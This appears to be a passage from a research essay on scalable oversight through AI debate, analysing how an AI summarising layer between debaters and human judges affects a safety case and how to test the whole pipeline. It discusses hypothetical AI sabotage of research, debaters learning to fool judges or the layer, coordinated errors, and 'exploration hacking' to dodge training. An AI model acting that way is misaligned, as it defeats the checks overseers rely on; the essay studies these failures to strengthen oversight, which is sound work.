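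A layer can shift the distribution of what the human judges even when the debaters do nothing. The triage rule in the fact-checking study sent 14.6% of sentences to people, so any kind of sentence could be up to 6.8 times as common among those as in the full set. A human error rate of 2% on the full set could in principle rise to nearly 14% on the sentences people received. The actual increase was much smaller. Unassisted workers were wrong on 19.4% of all sentences and 28.7% of the ones sent to people. When debaters are being trained, the two shifts multiply, because the debaters change what the layer receives and the layer changes what the human receives.

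Irving points out that researchers can always observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters. The company can therefore measure errors on the debates it actually gets. But it has to repeat the measurement whenever it updates the debaters or the layer, because each update changes the distribution.

Even the human's error rate could rise above 2% if too many debates tire the judges. In another comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley noted that manipulation may also push people's errors in a predictable direction.

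### What the debate safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one that Buhl and colleagues sketch argues that a research agent will not sabotage its work in a closed data centre. It has four main claims:

- Training has taught the debaters to play the game well.
- Playing well means that the agent is wrong in only a small fraction of cases.
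- Continued training keeps that fraction small during use.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The human judges matter most to the second claim, which requires their verdicts to reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. Buhl and colleagues already expect a model to imitate the human judges during training, so they divide this requirement into a limit on the humans' systematic error and a limit on the difference between the model's verdicts and theirs.

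Buhl and colleagues list three reasons why evidence about the humans might fall short. Good results on mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. Researchers may miss biases they do not know about. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, and say that no strong case is possible with current techniques.

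Small increases in error matter because of the last claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, and sabotage requires 35 bad ones that nobody catches. If each action independently has a 2% chance of being a bad one that nobody catches, the chance of reaching 35 is about 0.1%. At 3%, it is about 20%. The one percentage point that the layer added in the calculation above could therefore undermine the whole argument. The independence assumption would also be unsafe if the agent coordinated its errors.

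Placing an AI model between the debate and the human judge adds several assumptions to the guarantee. What the model shows the human must lead to the same verdict as the full debate would, or a better one. If the model chooses which judge sees each debate, its mistakes must not depend on anything a debater can control. The human must not defer to the model when it is wrong. These conditions must still hold after debaters have trained against the combined system.

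The existing check on the imitation would not catch a failure. Suppose the company trains the imitation on verdicts from people who read the layer's summaries. If the summaries drop turn 23, people accept the flawed paper and an accurate imitation does too, so the check shows no difference between them. To catch the error, the company would have to compare the imitation with people who had read the full debate.

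Researchers also disagree about how good human judgement is in this field. Buhl and colleagues limit their case to AI research questions on which they expect less systematic bias, such as conceptual and empirical problems without value judgements. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think (2026)* argues that research on aligning AI contains many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The result could be a convincing but badly misleading safety assessment, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. The disputed baseline is a relatively easy case because somebody could rerun the old method with better settings, but there is no such test for a claim that a new oversight method will work on future models.

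Better protocols might reduce the problem. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be wrong, and UK AISI lists a version of this among its open problems. In a pipeline with a layer, debaters would also need to be able to block views that are likely to mislead people. Otherwise, the critic could challenge a bad question but not a bad summary of the answer.

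Some protocols give no answer when small changes in the inputs could reverse the result, which makes them safer but less useful. The company's debate may be one of those cases, since the verdict depends on a single fact about the baseline.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose the company tests its pipeline on 300 debates with known answers and finds no wrong verdicts. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of debates, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 debates with no wrong verdicts.

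That conclusion requires the 300 debates to be independent. Three debates on each of 100 questions provide less evidence, because a weakness on one question may show up in all three or in none.

The conclusion also covers only debates from the same distribution. If training later makes some kinds of debate 50 times as common, a 1% limit allows a failure rate of 50%. The company could allow for that with a limit of 0.2%, but this would require about 1,500 clean debates and 500 hours of reading transcripts. Nobody knows in advance whether 50 is the right multiplier.

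A low average rate offers even less protection against a debater that can practise. If each new argument has an independent 1% chance of fooling the pipeline, a debater that tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can then reuse.

Most published results do not test this worst case. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued for fixed, assigned statements, so the results describe average performance, not performance on every claim an adversary could reach. Elasky and colleagues say they tested only a prerequisite of the debate safety case, namely whether a critic gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal.

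### Testing the whole pipeline

A more informative test would train the debaters against the whole pipeline, including triage, summaries, flags, advice and the human. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues is a partial template, because they could compare the judge's verdicts with known answers throughout training.

Their main measure of the judge was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that is wrong more often than chance. It counts both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so it can be used to detect a judge that accepts or rejects everything. A steady decline during training is a sign of judge hacking.

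The company could build its test from research papers with planted flaws, such as badly tuned baselines, and similar papers without planted flaws. Training would need far more verdicts than people could give, so a model would have to imitate the human judges between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, people would judge debates about papers that the debaters had not seen in training.

People would be randomly assigned to read the full transcript or use the layer. No one should judge the same debate both ways, because they would remember it. The company should report false acceptances, false rejections and missing verdicts separately.

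It would also need two sets of debaters, one trained against the pipeline with the layer and one trained against human judgement without it. The following failure rates are invented, but they show why:

| | Judged without the layer | Judged with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters trained without the layer | 30% | 20% |
| Debaters trained with the layer | 25% | 40% |

An ordinary test would use the debaters in the first row and show that the layer cuts failures from 30% to 20%. But if the company deploys the layer, its debaters will learn to exploit it, and the failure rate will be 40%. The fair comparison is between 30% and 40%, because those are the failure rates when each system faces debaters that have trained against it. Using only the debaters in the second row would exaggerate the harm, because they have specialised in fooling the layer and have not practised without it.

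Detecting a difference between 30% and 40% with 80% probability takes about 350 debates in each of those two conditions. If a transcript takes 20 minutes to read and a summary takes 2, that is around 130 hours of reading per checkpoint. Detecting a difference between 30% and 35% would take nearly 1,400 debates in each condition and about 500 hours. The company could run the smaller test regularly and the larger one only before important decisions.

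The test will probably make people look more careful than they are in ordinary work. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a companion list of open problems, notes that auditors struggle to stay attentive when almost every case they see is harmless. Judges will expect flaws if half of the test papers are flawed, but if only 2% are, the company needs 17,500 debates to collect 350 about flawed papers. It could test alertness with less extra work by planting a few flawed papers in the judges' normal workload.

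A good result would also mean less if the debaters had not searched hard for weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues warn of "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. One check they propose is to keep one debater fixed and continue training its opponent. The company could freeze the pipeline and the honest critic, then train the dishonest defender much more. If the defender starts winning more often, the earlier result was too optimistic. If it doesn't, the company has better evidence for that result, though the defender could still be avoiding an attack it knows would work.
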